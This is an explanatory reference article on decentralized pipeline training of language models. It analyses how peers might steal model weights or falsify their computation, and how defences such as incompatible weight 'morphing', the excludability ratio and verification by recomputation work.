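# Keeping model weights non-extractable while checking each stage's computation

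## How a model is trained on strangers' computers, one stage each

Decentralized training means training a machine-learning model on computers that belong to many independent owners and communicate over the internet. Most large language models come from a single company's datacenter. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 processors of one type, which *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) contrasts with its own system for training on home and rented machines. In Agora and similar networks, each machine holds only a consecutive slice of the model, so no owner ever has the whole model. The builders hope to sell use of the finished model, which works only if nobody can copy it. They also have to catch participants who return false results.

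### Weights, layers and the training step

A language model takes text, split into word fragments called tokens and converted to numbers, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this in a sequence of layers, which mostly multiply their inputs by large tables of numbers called weights. Training searches for good values for the weights. Anyone who has all the weights and knows how the layers fit together can run the model on any suitable hardware.

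Training repeats one step a great many times. In the forward pass a batch of text runs through the layers in order, each layer working on the output of the one before. At the end the program compares the predictions with the tokens that really came next and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. That figure is the weight's gradient. Last comes the update, which in its simplest form is

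$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, G,$$

where $W$ is a table of weights, $G$ the table of their gradients and $\eta$ a small step size.

For the forward pass, a layer needs only its own weights and its input. For the backward pass, it also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, which the next layer supplies. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) points out that a machine holding a middle layer therefore never has to hold any other layer's weights. Alexander Long founded Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora and most of the designs discussed below.

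### Copying the model or cutting it up

Under data parallelism, every machine holds the whole model. Each runs the forward and backward pass on different text, then all the machines average their gradients and apply the same update. This is the simplest way to train on many machines, but it works poorly on strangers' computers. An ordinary training setup stores about 16 bytes per weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages, at four bytes each). A model of 8.6 billion weights, the size of one that Pluralis trained in 2026, would therefore need about 138 gigabytes by this reference's arithmetic, while a high-end gaming card has 24. The gradients are also as large as the model, and Avraham and colleagues put a single exchange of them over a home connection at tens of minutes. Every participant also ends up with a complete copy of the model.

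Pipeline parallelism cuts the model into stages, each a consecutive block of layers, and gives each machine one stage. With $S$ stages the model computes

$$X_i = f_i(X_{i-1};\, \theta_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, S,$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of stage $i$, $X_0$ is the text and $X_i$ is what stage $i$ hands on. The numbers that pass forward from one stage to the next are activations. Those that pass back during training are activation gradients.

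These messages are large too. In the Pluralis model, a text of 4,096 tokens produces 5,120 numbers per token at every boundary, or about 671 megabits, which Agora compresses roughly a hundredfold. However, *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) observes that as a layer gets wider, the computation inside a stage grows roughly with the cube of the width, while the traffic between stages grows only with the square. Training a bigger model therefore involves relatively less waiting for the network.

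If one machine in a bare pipeline drops out, its part of the model is gone. Real systems therefore combine the two methods. They cut the model into $S$ stages and give each stage to $R$ machines, called replicas, which all hold that stage's weights but process different text. This makes a grid of $S \times R$ machines. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) expect roughly 10 to 100 stages and 3 to 100 replicas of each.

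### One batch through twelve machines

In an invented example, a network has four stages and three replicas of each. The machines are 1A, 1B and 1C for stage 1, and so on up to 4C. The routing follows Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture*, in which each machine sends its output directly to the least busy machine of the next stage. (In the earlier version of Agora, separate coordinating programs carried the messages.) One batch travels through 1B, 2A, 3C and 4B.

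| Step | Machine | Holds | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1B | Stage 1 weights, including the table that turns tokens into numbers | The text | Activations to 2A |
| 2 | 2A | Stage 2 weights | Activations from 1B | Activations to 3C |
| 3 | 3C | Stage 3 weights | Activations from 2A | Activations to 4B |
| 4 | 4B | Stage 4 weights, including the layer that produces predictions | Activations from 3C and the true next tokens | The loss to 1B, activation gradients to 3C |
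| 5 | 3C | Stage 3 weights and its saved input from step 3 | Activation gradients from 4B | Activation gradients to 2A |
| 6 | 2A | Stage 2 weights and its saved input from step 2 | Activation gradients from 3C | Activation gradients to 1B |
| 7 | 1B | Stage 1 weights and the text | Activation gradients from 2A | Nothing further |

During the backward pass, each machine also computes the gradients of its own weights and keeps them. While one machine works on a batch, the others process other batches, so none sits idle. The owner of 2A can read every weight of stage 2 and every number that passes through 2A. The machine holds little information about the rest of the pipeline beyond a list of the machines in stage 3.

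After enough batches, the machines update their weights. The replicas of a stage have to communicate for this, because 2A, 2B and 2C have processed different text and their weights would diverge if each updated independently. In the design of Ryabinin and colleagues, the replicas average their gradients and then take the same step. In Agora, each replica takes its own step, and at intervals the replicas of a stage average 5% of their weights, working through the whole stage in rotation. This greatly reduces traffic, but it also means that two honest replicas of a stage hold slightly different weights at any given moment and return slightly different activations for the same input.

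Suppose 2C disconnects and a stranger offers a replacement. The new machine needs the current stage 2 weights before it can help, so it downloads them, along with the running averages that the update uses. Under SWARM, they come from 2A or 2B. In Agora's 2026 run, the company's own machines also copied from a live replica, while outside contributors downloaded a recent copy from cloud storage. Either way, joining gives the new machine a complete copy of one stage, and its owner is not required to delete that copy when the machine leaves.

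### False numbers and stolen stages

The owner of 2A could save almost all the electricity by sending random numbers in the shape of activations, and if the network pays by the batch, these may earn as much as real ones. Other peers (untrusted participants, who may each run one machine or several) may want to wreck the model even at a loss. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a machine can send false numbers: a constant such as all zeros, random values, the true values multiplied by some factor or with some signs flipped, true values plus noise, old values from an earlier step, and noise shaped to match the statistics of honest output.

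Data parallelism has established defences because every participant submits a gradient for the whole model, so an averaging rule can discount the outliers. In a pipeline, false numbers go straight into another participant's computation. If 2A sends garbage, 3C processes it correctly and 4B computes a meaningless loss from the result. Both then compute wrong gradients for their own weights, and averaging spreads part of the damage to the other replicas of their stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that a small corruption can grow from stage to stage and become noticeable only further down, where an honest machine appears to be the source of the error.

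Training tolerates some error. Long notes that several standard techniques deliberately add randomness, and that the finished model may be just as good despite a few worthless contributions. So a network has to keep cheating rare and unprofitable, but it doesn't have to catch every false number.

The other worry is that a peer computes everything correctly but keeps a copy of its stage. One stage is useless alone, but the owner of 2A can save stage 2, leave, come back under another name, and perhaps land in stage 3. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack. If every stage is open to newcomers and each arrival is assigned one at random, a single machine needs on average a little over eight arrivals to have held all four stages, and about 41 for a model with 13 stages (both figures are this reference's own calculation). The copies date from different moments, but weights change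 slowly during training and stop changing once the network is only serving the finished model.

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities. Peer-to-peer systems protect themselves by giving several participants the same job or by splitting a secret among several participants, and both methods fail if those participants are really one party. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's classic analysis, showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal everyone's resources are and how well the honest parties coordinate. Making each identity prove that it has real hardware limits how many names an attacker can use at once. A party with ten times the minimum hardware can still pass for ten participants, but not for a thousand. However, Douceur also proved that if the tests do not all happen at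 the same time, a single machine can pass them under any number of names in succession. Douceur was not writing about model weights, but a thief with one graphics card could use this method to collect a model's stages one after another, under a new name each time.

A network that admits anyone with a suitable machine doesn't check who they are, so joining again under a new name takes little more than opening a new account. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes a scheme that treats newcomers as untrusted, admits at most half as many of them as there are trusted peers, and makes the rest queue. This stops an attacker from flooding the network, but a patient collector who does honest work and joins under one name at a time would probably get through. Invitations or identity checks would do more, but they would turn away some of the strangers whose hardware the network wants.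 Agora does have a central gatekeeper, which admits machines and chooses their stage.

False names also help a peer cheat. If stage 2 settled disputes by a vote among its three replicas, a peer who ran two of them under different names would win every vote.

### Why the model has to stay inside

A volunteer project can tolerate participants copying the weights, since it can publish them anyway. Copying becomes a problem when contributors expect to be paid from the model's earnings. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, December 2024) proposed paying them this way.

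Long's case starts with how much computing power volunteers can supply. The largest volunteer effort on record, the protein-simulation project Folding@home, peaked at about 1.2 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) in March 2020. The processors that Meta planned to acquire by the end of 2024 would total roughly 350 exaFLOPS. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, drew some 17 gigawatts of power in 2022, while all those Meta processors would draw 0.24 gigawatts at full load. Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train a language model, so the comparison is evidence that payment attracts hardware on an enormous scale, but not that it would attract hardware suited to training.

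Protocol Learning pays contributors in ownership of the model. Anyone who wants to query the finished model needs a credential. The network issues credentials to contributors in proportion to the computing they supplied, and contributors can sell them to users. Paying a fixed wage would allow the weights to be public, but Long rejected this in the earlier essay, mainly because somebody would have to raise the money beforehand, and because people paid per operation have no reason to care whether the model turns out well. With ownership, nobody has to put up capital at the start, and contributors earn nothing if the model is bad.

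Ownership gives people only a weak reason to be honest. A peer who fakes a ten-thousandth of the work still collects the full share for it but, as a part-owner, bears only about a ten-thousandth of the harm (this reasoning is the reference's own). In the December paper, Long also sees a clear incentive to falsify work and concludes that the network must verify it.

The credentials have value only while the model runs nowhere but on the network. Running a model across home connections costs more than running it in one efficient datacenter, so anyone who obtained the full weights could undercut the people who paid for the training. Economists call the ability to shut out people who do not pay "excludability", and Long and colleagues base their whole business case on it. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) describes the rule that no participant can see the full set of weights as the "single compromise"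 that makes an open project pay for itself.

So the proposal needs to keep the model inside the network and have the work checked. Long wanted each machine to send a compact proof along with its results, but found no effective method for the largest models. The fallback was recomputation, in which another party occasionally repeats the calculation and compares the answers, and a contributor caught cheating loses a deposit. To repeat what 2A did, the checker has to run stage 2. The straightforward way to do that is to hold the stage's weights, which gives another stranger a piece of the model. Can a network check the work of every stage without making the whole model easier to steal?

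## What it means for weights to be non-extractable

Whether checking makes a model easier to steal depends on what counts as stealing it. Someone who says that a network's weights cannot get out may mean any of four things:

- No peer holds every stage at one moment.
- No peer can collect every stage over time.
- No coalition (peers who share one controller, or who share what they learn) can get an equivalent model for much less than the cost of training it.
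- Nobody except its holder knows the weights of a stage.

In the December 2024 paper on Protocol Learning, Long requires that no actor or group of actors can ever extract a usable version of the model with less compute than training it from scratch would take. Long had used almost the same words in an essay two months earlier. The paper also has a blunter version, in which the full weights can never leave the network, but the business case doesn't need it. Long and colleagues allow the code and the training data to be public, so a rival who spends as much as the owners did can train an equal model. That is ordinary competition, whereas a rival who gets the same model for almost nothing is a problem for the owners. This reference uses "non-extractability" for the requirement about compute.

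In a pipeline, a peer with fewer machines than there are stages cannot hold every stage at once. This protection is weak because peers can pool their copies. By this reference's calculation, in a network with 20 stages, 10 replicas of each, and machines assigned to stages at random, a coalition with 20% of the machines has a 10% chance of holding all 20 stages at any given moment. A coalition with 30% has a 56% chance. An honest majority is therefore not enough, and the scheme needs the stronger assumption, which Long and colleagues also make, that any one attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines.

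A ban on collecting all the stages over time is both too weak and too strict. It is too weak because a thief may get a working model without one of the stages, or without taking any weights. It is also too strict, since a thief who has copied every stage may still have no working model if the network keeps changing the weights so that copies from different days do not work together.

Non-extractability doesn't require each stage to be secret, which is a much stronger condition. Any pipeline with replicas already lacks that secrecy, since several strangers hold the same weights. If a hundred people hold stage 7 and none of them can get the other 19 stages, the model is safe. It is at risk when the same people obtain many different stages. A verifier (any party that checks a stage's output) therefore doesn't make the model extractable just by holding that stage's weights, though each extra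 holder gives a thief more opportunities. Long and colleagues rely on replicas both to check for malicious activity and to cover for machines that drop out.

### The excludability ratio

Long and colleagues turn the claim about cost into a number. Let $\widehat{M}$ be the network's model and $M'$ the attacker's, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be some measure of performance. The attacker's model counts as equivalent if

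$$|\mathcal{P}(\widehat{M}) - \mathcal{P}(M')| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance fixed in advance. One example they give is 0.5 points of perplexity on text held back from training. (Perplexity is another way to express the loss: at a perplexity of 20, the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.) The excludability ratio is then

$$\mathcal{E}_r = \frac{\mathcal{C}(M')}{\mathcal{C}(\widehat{M})},$$

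where $\mathcal{C}$ is the compute that each model took, in operations, processor-hours or money. An attacker who trains a copy from scratch has a ratio of one. An attacker who breaks in and downloads all the weights has a ratio of zero.

The definition assumes that the attacker uses the best possible attack, which nobody can know. Researchers can only measure the ratio for attacks they have thought of, so the true ratio may be lower than the measured one but not higher. Loss also falls slowly near the end of training, so an honest run that stopped early might land within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Some of the attacker's apparent saving in compute would then come from the tolerance, and a fair test would compare the attack with the honest run that lands within $\varepsilon$ using the least compute. Both points are this reference's own.

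A more awkward problem is that the numerator includes the compute the attacker spent taking part in the network. A coalition that supplied 30% of the machines and obtained all the stages would have a respectable ratio of about 0.3, even though the network rewarded that work with ownership of the model and the theft itself took almost no unrewarded compute. For an attacker who is also a contributor, this report would count only the compute that the network does not reward.

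Long and colleagues judge that a ratio above 0.1 very likely puts extraction out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions, because a tenth of an enormous amount of compute is still enormous. Whether that holds depends on prices, which they don't give. In the October essay, Long mentions BLOOM, an open model that a coalition of about a thousand researchers trained in 117 days for roughly €3 million. A tenth of that is €300,000, which a small company could afford. A tenth of the hardware used to train Llama 3 405B is about 1,638 processors for the length of the original run. No hobbyist has that, but a cloud company might, and a company that already sells access to models would have the most to gain from a stolen one.

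Cheaper compute leaves the ratio where it was, since the cost of stealing and the cost of training fall together. It does change who can afford the attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the price of compute halves every two years. After four years, an attack with a ratio of 0.1 costs 2.5% of the original training bill. After about six and a half years, training the whole model from scratch costs what the attack cost at the start. The 0.1 threshold therefore can't hold indefinitely for any given model. It may not have to, because the same cheap compute lets competitors train better models and the old one earns less. On this reference's reading, theft pays at time $t$ when

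$$\mathcal{E}_r \cdot K(t) < V(t),$$

where $K(t)$ is what training the model from scratch would cost at that date and $V(t)$ is what a copy could still earn. A fixed threshold of 0.1 says nothing about $V$. A very profitable model needs a higher ratio than one that barely covers its costs.

### Why cutting up the model is not enough

Long and colleagues also calculate the probability that an attacker collects every stage when copies from different times are compatible. They assume $S$ stages with $R$ replicas each, and a pool of machines much larger than the $RS$ places to fill. The attacker controls a share $p$ of the pool, and the network fills the places at random in each of $T$ rounds.

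A given place goes to somebody else with probability $1-p$. The attacker misses all $R$ replicas of a stage in one round with probability $(1-p)^R$, and misses them in every one of the $T$ rounds with probability $(1-p)^{RT}$. The chance of having held that stage at least once is therefore $1-(1-p)^{RT}$. If the stages are roughly independent, the chance of having held all of them is

$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S \approx (pRT)^S.$$

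The approximation works only when $pRT$ is small. Long and colleagues say that the attack succeeds once $T$ reaches about $1/(pR)$, but this underestimates the number of rounds needed. At that point the approximate formula gives a probability of 1, while the exact formula gives only about 1% for ten stages. For an even chance, the attacker needs about 2.7 times as many rounds with ten stages and about 5 times as many with a hundred (this reference's calculation).

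That delay doesn't save the scheme. Suppose an attacker has 10 machines in a pool of 10,000, so $p = 0.001$, and the network has 20 stages with 10 replicas of each. Ten machines can never hold 20 stages at once. Over many rounds, by this reference's calculation from the exact formula, the picture changes:

| Rounds of assignment | Chance of having held a given stage | Chance of having held all 20 |
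|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | Practically zero |
| 100 | 63% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 300 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 99.9% |

The attacker's chance of success rises from almost zero to near certainty within a tenfold increase in time. Ten machines out of 10,000 also do only about a thousandth of the network's work. If the collection finishes during training, the ratio is about 0.001, and the network will have paid the attacker for the honest work those machines did.

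How long this takes depends on the length of a round. Long and colleagues describe millions or billions of time steps, but there is no reason for a working network to reshuffle its machines at every step. If each machine keeps its stage until it leaves, a thief has to leave and come back under a new name to get another draw. 500 rounds take about three weeks at one draw an hour, and well over a year at one a day. Waiting periods and fixed assignments therefore slow a thief down, but a popular model may stay in service long enough anyway. A patient thief would also benefit from waiting until training finishes, because the copies no longer go out of date after that.

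### A thief with one stage missing

Suppose the attacker has collected 19 of the 20 stages and never gets the last one. The attacker has not broken the rule against collecting every stage. Long and colleagues note that the attacker can still freeze the collected weights and train only the missing ones, and that the ratio is then the fraction of the original compute that this training takes.

Research on crash recovery suggests that the fraction could be small. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, wanted to rescue a training run in which every machine holding some stage fails at once. Their method, CheckFree, fills the gap with a weighted average of the two neighbouring stages,

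$$W_i = \frac{\omega_{i-1} W_{i-1} + \omega_{i+1} W_{i+1}}{\omega_{i-1} + \omega_{i+1}},$$

where each $\omega$ is the squared size of that neighbour's latest gradient, so that the neighbour with more still to learn counts for more. Training then simply continues, with a slightly larger step size. This works because each layer of a modern language model adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, and neighbouring layers overlap in what they do. In a model of 500 million weights, averaging did clearly better than copying one neighbour, and copying did better than starting the stage from random numbers.

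On models of up to 1.5 billion weights, with a 5–10% chance per hour of losing a stage, the method and its extension trained up to 12% faster than a system in which each machine keeps a spare copy of the next stage. This doesn't directly show how much a thief would have to spend, because the whole model was still learning after each loss, whereas a thief wants to restore a finished model to its final quality. The first and last stages are also harder to replace because they have only one neighbour and do more specialised work, so replacing either with a plain copy of its neighbour causes a large drop in performance. Plain averaging also can't restore two adjacent missing stages.

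The following rough estimate is this reference's own. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass. To retrain one middle stage out of 20, the thief still has to run the forward pass through the whole model and send activation gradients back through its later half, which takes a little over half the usual training compute per token. Most of the reduction would have to come from using fewer tokens. If 5% of the original text were enough, the ratio would be below 0.03.

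The thief might do better still by running machines in both stages 6 and 8. Whenever a batch passes through both machines, the thief gets stage 7's input and output. The thief could then train a replacement for stage 7 on these pairs without any computation from the other stages. Nobody appears to have tested this attack, but it follows from how a pipeline passes messages between stages.

### Copying the answers

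An attacker can also ignore the weights and use distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the answers of the existing one (the teacher). No arrangement of the weights prevents this, because the network's purpose is to sell those answers.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute this saves, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. The student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. They found that distillation beats ordinary training if somebody already has a teacher, as a thief always does, and the student's training budget stays below a level that rises with the student's size. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training does at least as well, and a stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student.

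By their formula, training the original model on $D$ tokens takes $3FD$ of compute, where $F$ is the compute for one forward pass per token. A student of the same size that learns from $D_S$ tokens takes $3FD_S$ for its own training, plus $FD_S$ to run the teacher. The ratio of the student's compute to the original's is $4D_S/(3D)$, which falls to 0.1 only if the student matches the original after training on 7.5% as many tokens (this reference's arithmetic). That seems optimistic for a full equivalent of a large model, since distillation helps most when data is short. A smaller student with a few valuable skills is much easier to produce.

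Companies also seem to use the technique this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy group SCSP, reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 28.8 million further exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and SCSP presents them as such.

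The effect on the student models is harder to establish. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found that distillation was in mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples to improve an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. Reuters also reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

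So the excludability ratio depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{P}$. A distilled model may never come within the tolerance when measured by perplexity on general text, but it may do so cheaply when measured by the coding tasks that customers pay for, especially if the attacker starts from a good model whose weights are already public. Performance on those coding tasks is the relevant measure for the owners' income.

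Existing defences against distillation are weak. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested defences that act on a model's outputs and found them generally insufficient. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that any defence should be judged against a stated number of queries and a stated number of distinct prompts, since an attacker's success depends on both. Anthropic traced its alleged attackers through IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata. A network that sells transferable credentials to strangers would probably know less about its customers, but each query uses up a credential, so a distiller at least pays the owners.

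Peers may be able to get the model's answers without buying them. The last stage computes the full list of probabilities, which is more than most customers receive and is what Busbridge and colleagues gave their student models. By this reference's reasoning, a peer with machines in the first and last stages could record customers' text along with those probabilities while earning rewards.

Distillation therefore sets an upper limit on the ratio, and protecting the weights cannot raise that limit. Making the weights harder to steal is worth the expense only until stealing them costs more than buying enough answers to train an equally useful model.

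### An organiser with a copy of everything

Training runs crash, so somebody usually saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. If the organiser of a network stores checkpoints of every stage from the same moment, the organiser has the whole model, though no peer has gained anything. Three of the four claims, all except the one about stage secrecy, concern only peers and coalitions of peers, so they can still hold. Long's promise does not hold, because it covers "any actor". The excludability ratio is zero for the organiser and for anyone who breaks into the organiser's storage.

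A network's weights can therefore be non-extractable by its contributors, who must still trust the organiser not to sell or lose the model. Long allowed for something like this in the October essay, where the simplest version of the idea has a trusted authority hand out the trained layers.

Doing without that copy creates other risks. Blagoev and colleagues describe one alternative, in which each machine also stores the next stage. The run can then survive the loss of a stage, but every peer gets two stages, so a thief in a 20-stage network could obtain all of them with ten well-placed machines. CheckFree stores no spare stages and relies on the network's ability to rebuild a lost middle stage from the stages next to it, but a thief who is missing that stage can rebuild it the same way.

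## Making stages from different times incompatible

A thief who copies a model one stage at a time needs copies from different dates to fit together. At NeurIPS 2025, Long and colleagues presented a way to prevent this, called Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs). At regular intervals, the machines on both sides of every stage boundary rewrite some of their weights. The whole model still computes the same function, but a stage copied today doesn't fit a neighbour copied last week.

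### How a morphing step works

Multiplying by a matrix and then by its inverse changes nothing. Suppose stage 1 ends by multiplying its numbers by a weight matrix $V$, and stage 2 begins by multiplying what arrives by a weight matrix $U$. For any invertible matrix $T$,

$$VU = V\,T\,T^{-1}\,U = (VT)(T^{-1}U).$$

In a morphing step, a stage 1 machine draws a random $T$, computes its inverse and sends both to stage 2. Stage 1 replaces $V$ with $VT$, stage 2 replaces $U$ with $T^{-1}U$, and both stages delete $T$. The activations crossing the boundary then carry the same information in a different basis. Each later morphing step applies a fresh $T$ on top of the earlier ones.

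In a toy example with two numbers at the boundary, let

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad U=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad VU=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,1)$ gives the output $(6,3)$. Two morphing steps follow, with

$$T(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad T(2)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the first step the weights are

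$$V(1)=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad U(1)=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\3&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and after the second they are

$$V(2)=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad U(2)=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $V(1)U(1)$ and $V(2)U(2)$ equal the original $VU$, so the network's customers notice nothing. A thief who copied stage 1 before the first step and stage 2 after the second gets

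$$V\,U(2)=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(1,1)$ into $(0,-3)$.

To repair the mismatch, the thief needs the bridge matrix, which is the product of all the transforms applied between the two copies:

$$\hat{T} = T(t+1)\,T(t+2)\cdots T(t').$$

In this example, the bridge matrix is $T(1)T(2)$, which only flips the sign of the second number and is easy to guess. Guessing is infeasible at a real boundary. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models in the experiments, represents each token with 2,048 numbers, so each bridge matrix has about 4.2 million entries.

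A machine in stage 2 sees the transform for each step it takes part in, so it can make stages that are one step apart compatible. Long and colleagues therefore make newcomers wait two steps before getting a stage. With a morphing step every 30 seconds, the wait is one minute.

### Skip connections and normalisation

In the toy example, the first matrix of a stage depends only on the transforms at the boundary before it, and the last matrix only on those at the boundary after it. If every stage were like this, a thief with copies of stage 7 from Monday and Friday could combine the front of Monday's copy with the back of Friday's. Long and colleagues call such a stage partially incompatible.

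Transformers, the design behind most current language models, make this harder. The input to which a layer adds its correction travels past the layer on a direct path, the skip connection. That input arrives in the basis of one boundary and has to leave in the basis of the next. UPMs put an extra matrix $Q$ on the path, and every morphing step updates it:

$$Q \leftarrow T_{\text{before}}^{-1}\; Q\; T_{\text{after}}.$$

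A layer has two skip connections, so it has a third transform in the middle, but the principle is the same. $Q$ depends on both boundaries, so the front of the stage can't be cleanly separated from the back. Long and colleagues call this full incompatibility, and their security estimate depends on it.

Normalisation also has to change. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's numbers by their root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Applying a transform before either operation generally gives a different result from applying it afterwards. UPMs therefore move the learned factors into the next weight matrix and compute the size from $XQ_n$ instead of the activations $X$. $Q_n$ starts as a random orthogonal matrix, and each morphing step multiplies it by $T^{-1}$, so the transforms cancel before the size is computed.

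An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects points without changing any length or angle. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026), from a separate project on hiding users' text from a server, proves that RMSNorm with the same scale factor for every coordinate gives the same result whether an orthogonal transform is applied before or after it. We infer that UPMs could do without $Q_n$ if every $T$ is orthogonal. More general transforms need it.

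Long and colleagues mostly use orthogonal transforms, drawn uniformly at random. The inverse of each is its transpose, so finding it needs no extra computation. Rounding errors also stay manageable, since their bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas it grows exponentially for transforms that stretch some directions more than others. They also tested transforms that stretch slightly, with a parameter $\varepsilon$ that sets how uneven the stretching can be, because they expected these to be harder for a thief to undo by further training.

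### Why training uses Muon

During training, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) has to work in a basis that keeps changing. If the weights change from $W$ to $WT$, the gradient changes from $G$ to $G(T^{-1})^{\top}$. For an orthogonal $T$, $(T^{-1})^{\top}=T$, so the gradient is multiplied by $T$ just as the weights are. A running average of past gradients can then be converted to the new basis by multiplying it by $T$ too.

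Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also keeps a running average of the squared gradients, and squaring loses the signs. The gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both square to $(1,1)$. The same orthogonal transform can turn one into $(\sqrt2,0)$ and the other into $(0,\sqrt2)$, with squares $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The transformed squares therefore cannot be computed from the original squares alone.

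Muon, a newer optimizer, stores only the plain average $M$. It factors $M$ as $ASB^{\top}$, where $A$ and $B$ have perpendicular unit columns and $S$ holds the sizes, and uses $AB^{\top}$ for the update. Replacing $M$ with $MT$ changes the update to $AB^{\top}T$. Training in the new basis is therefore exactly the same as the old training, apart from the change of coordinates.

The equivalence fails with stretching transforms. Long and colleagues point out that storing the product of all the transforms so far could restore it, but whoever held that product could undo them all.

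### The odds of collecting a matching set

Long and colleagues estimate how much protection this gives using the earlier set-up of $S$ stages, $R$ replicas of each and an attacker with a share $p$ of the pool, but $T$ now counts morphing steps. The attacker can convert copies only between adjacent steps, so a collection is useful only if it covers every stage within three consecutive steps. All the copies can then be converted to the middle step.

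Three steps offer $3R$ places in each stage. The chance of getting at least one of them is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^{3R},$$

and the chance of covering all the stages in the same three steps is $q^S$. In $T$ steps there are $T-2$ such windows. If they are roughly independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\left(1-q^S\right)^{T-2} \approx (T-2)(3pR)^S.$$

Without morphing, the chance was about $(pRT)^S$, so waiting twice as long doubled the chance for every stage and multiplied the overall chance by about $2^S$. Waiting twice as long only doubles the overall chance with morphing, because time is no longer raised to the power $S$.

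The following figures are this report's own calculations for the earlier network of 20 stages, 10 replicas and 10,000 machines. They are based on a morphing step every 30 seconds for a year, or about 1.05 million steps.

| Attacker's machines | Chance of getting a given stage within three steps | Chance of a matching set within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | About 3 in $10^{25}$ |
| 100 | 26% | About 2 in a million |
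| 200 | 45% | 14% |
| 300 | 60% | Practically certain |

Morphing reduces the chance of success for the thief with ten machines from almost certain to zero. But the protection fails as the thief's share of the pool rises from 1% to 3%, far short of a majority. Long and colleagues' rule of thumb is to keep $3pR$ below about 0.2, which here means the thief must control fewer than 67 machines. Adding replicas lowers that limit.

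Like the formula without morphing, this one assumes random assignment, a large pool and an attacker who holds a small share of it. It also relies on the two-step wait. It again overstates the attacker's chances by assuming a fresh assignment at every step. In practice, someone with 300 machines would get far fewer than a million draws a year.

Partial incompatibility gives much weaker protection. The attacker then needs each pair of neighbouring stages within three steps, but can collect different pairs on different occasions. The chance becomes

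$$\left[1-(1-q^2)^{T-2}\right]^{S-1} \approx \left[(T-2)(3pR)^2\right]^{S-1},$$

with time inside the power again. Under the same assumptions, the thief with ten machines reaches an even chance after about 3,800 steps, or 32 hours (this reference's calculation). Almost all of the protection in the table therefore comes from the claim that nobody can separate a stage's two boundaries.

### What the experiments measured

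Long and colleagues first tested whether morphing leaves a finished model intact. They applied 10,000 morphing steps to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and evaluated them on Wikipedia text. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity changed by less than 0.01 and the predicted probabilities barely changed. In the 16-bit formats that are common for serving models, errors accumulated until the models were useless. The fix is to keep a high-precision copy of the weights on disk, apply every transform to that copy, and load a rounded version onto the graphics card. All the formats stayed stable with this method.

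Ten thousand steps at 30-second intervals cover only three and a half days of service. The error bound for the high-precision copy is then about one part in a million, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps. A year of morphing would raise the bound to about one part in ten thousand by this reference's extrapolation, which shouldn't matter.

Morphing adds little overhead. For Llama 3.2 1B on one datacenter processor, a morphing step took about 0.05 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating the random matrix. Long and colleagues put the added delay at about 3%. One step every 30 seconds would add only 0.17%, so the 3% is presumably the total for all the boundaries in the model. Bandwidth use rose by only about 0.1%, because each transform is half the size of the activations for one batch and the network sends it only twice a minute. The extra matrices for skip connections and normalisation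 increased memory use by about 10%.

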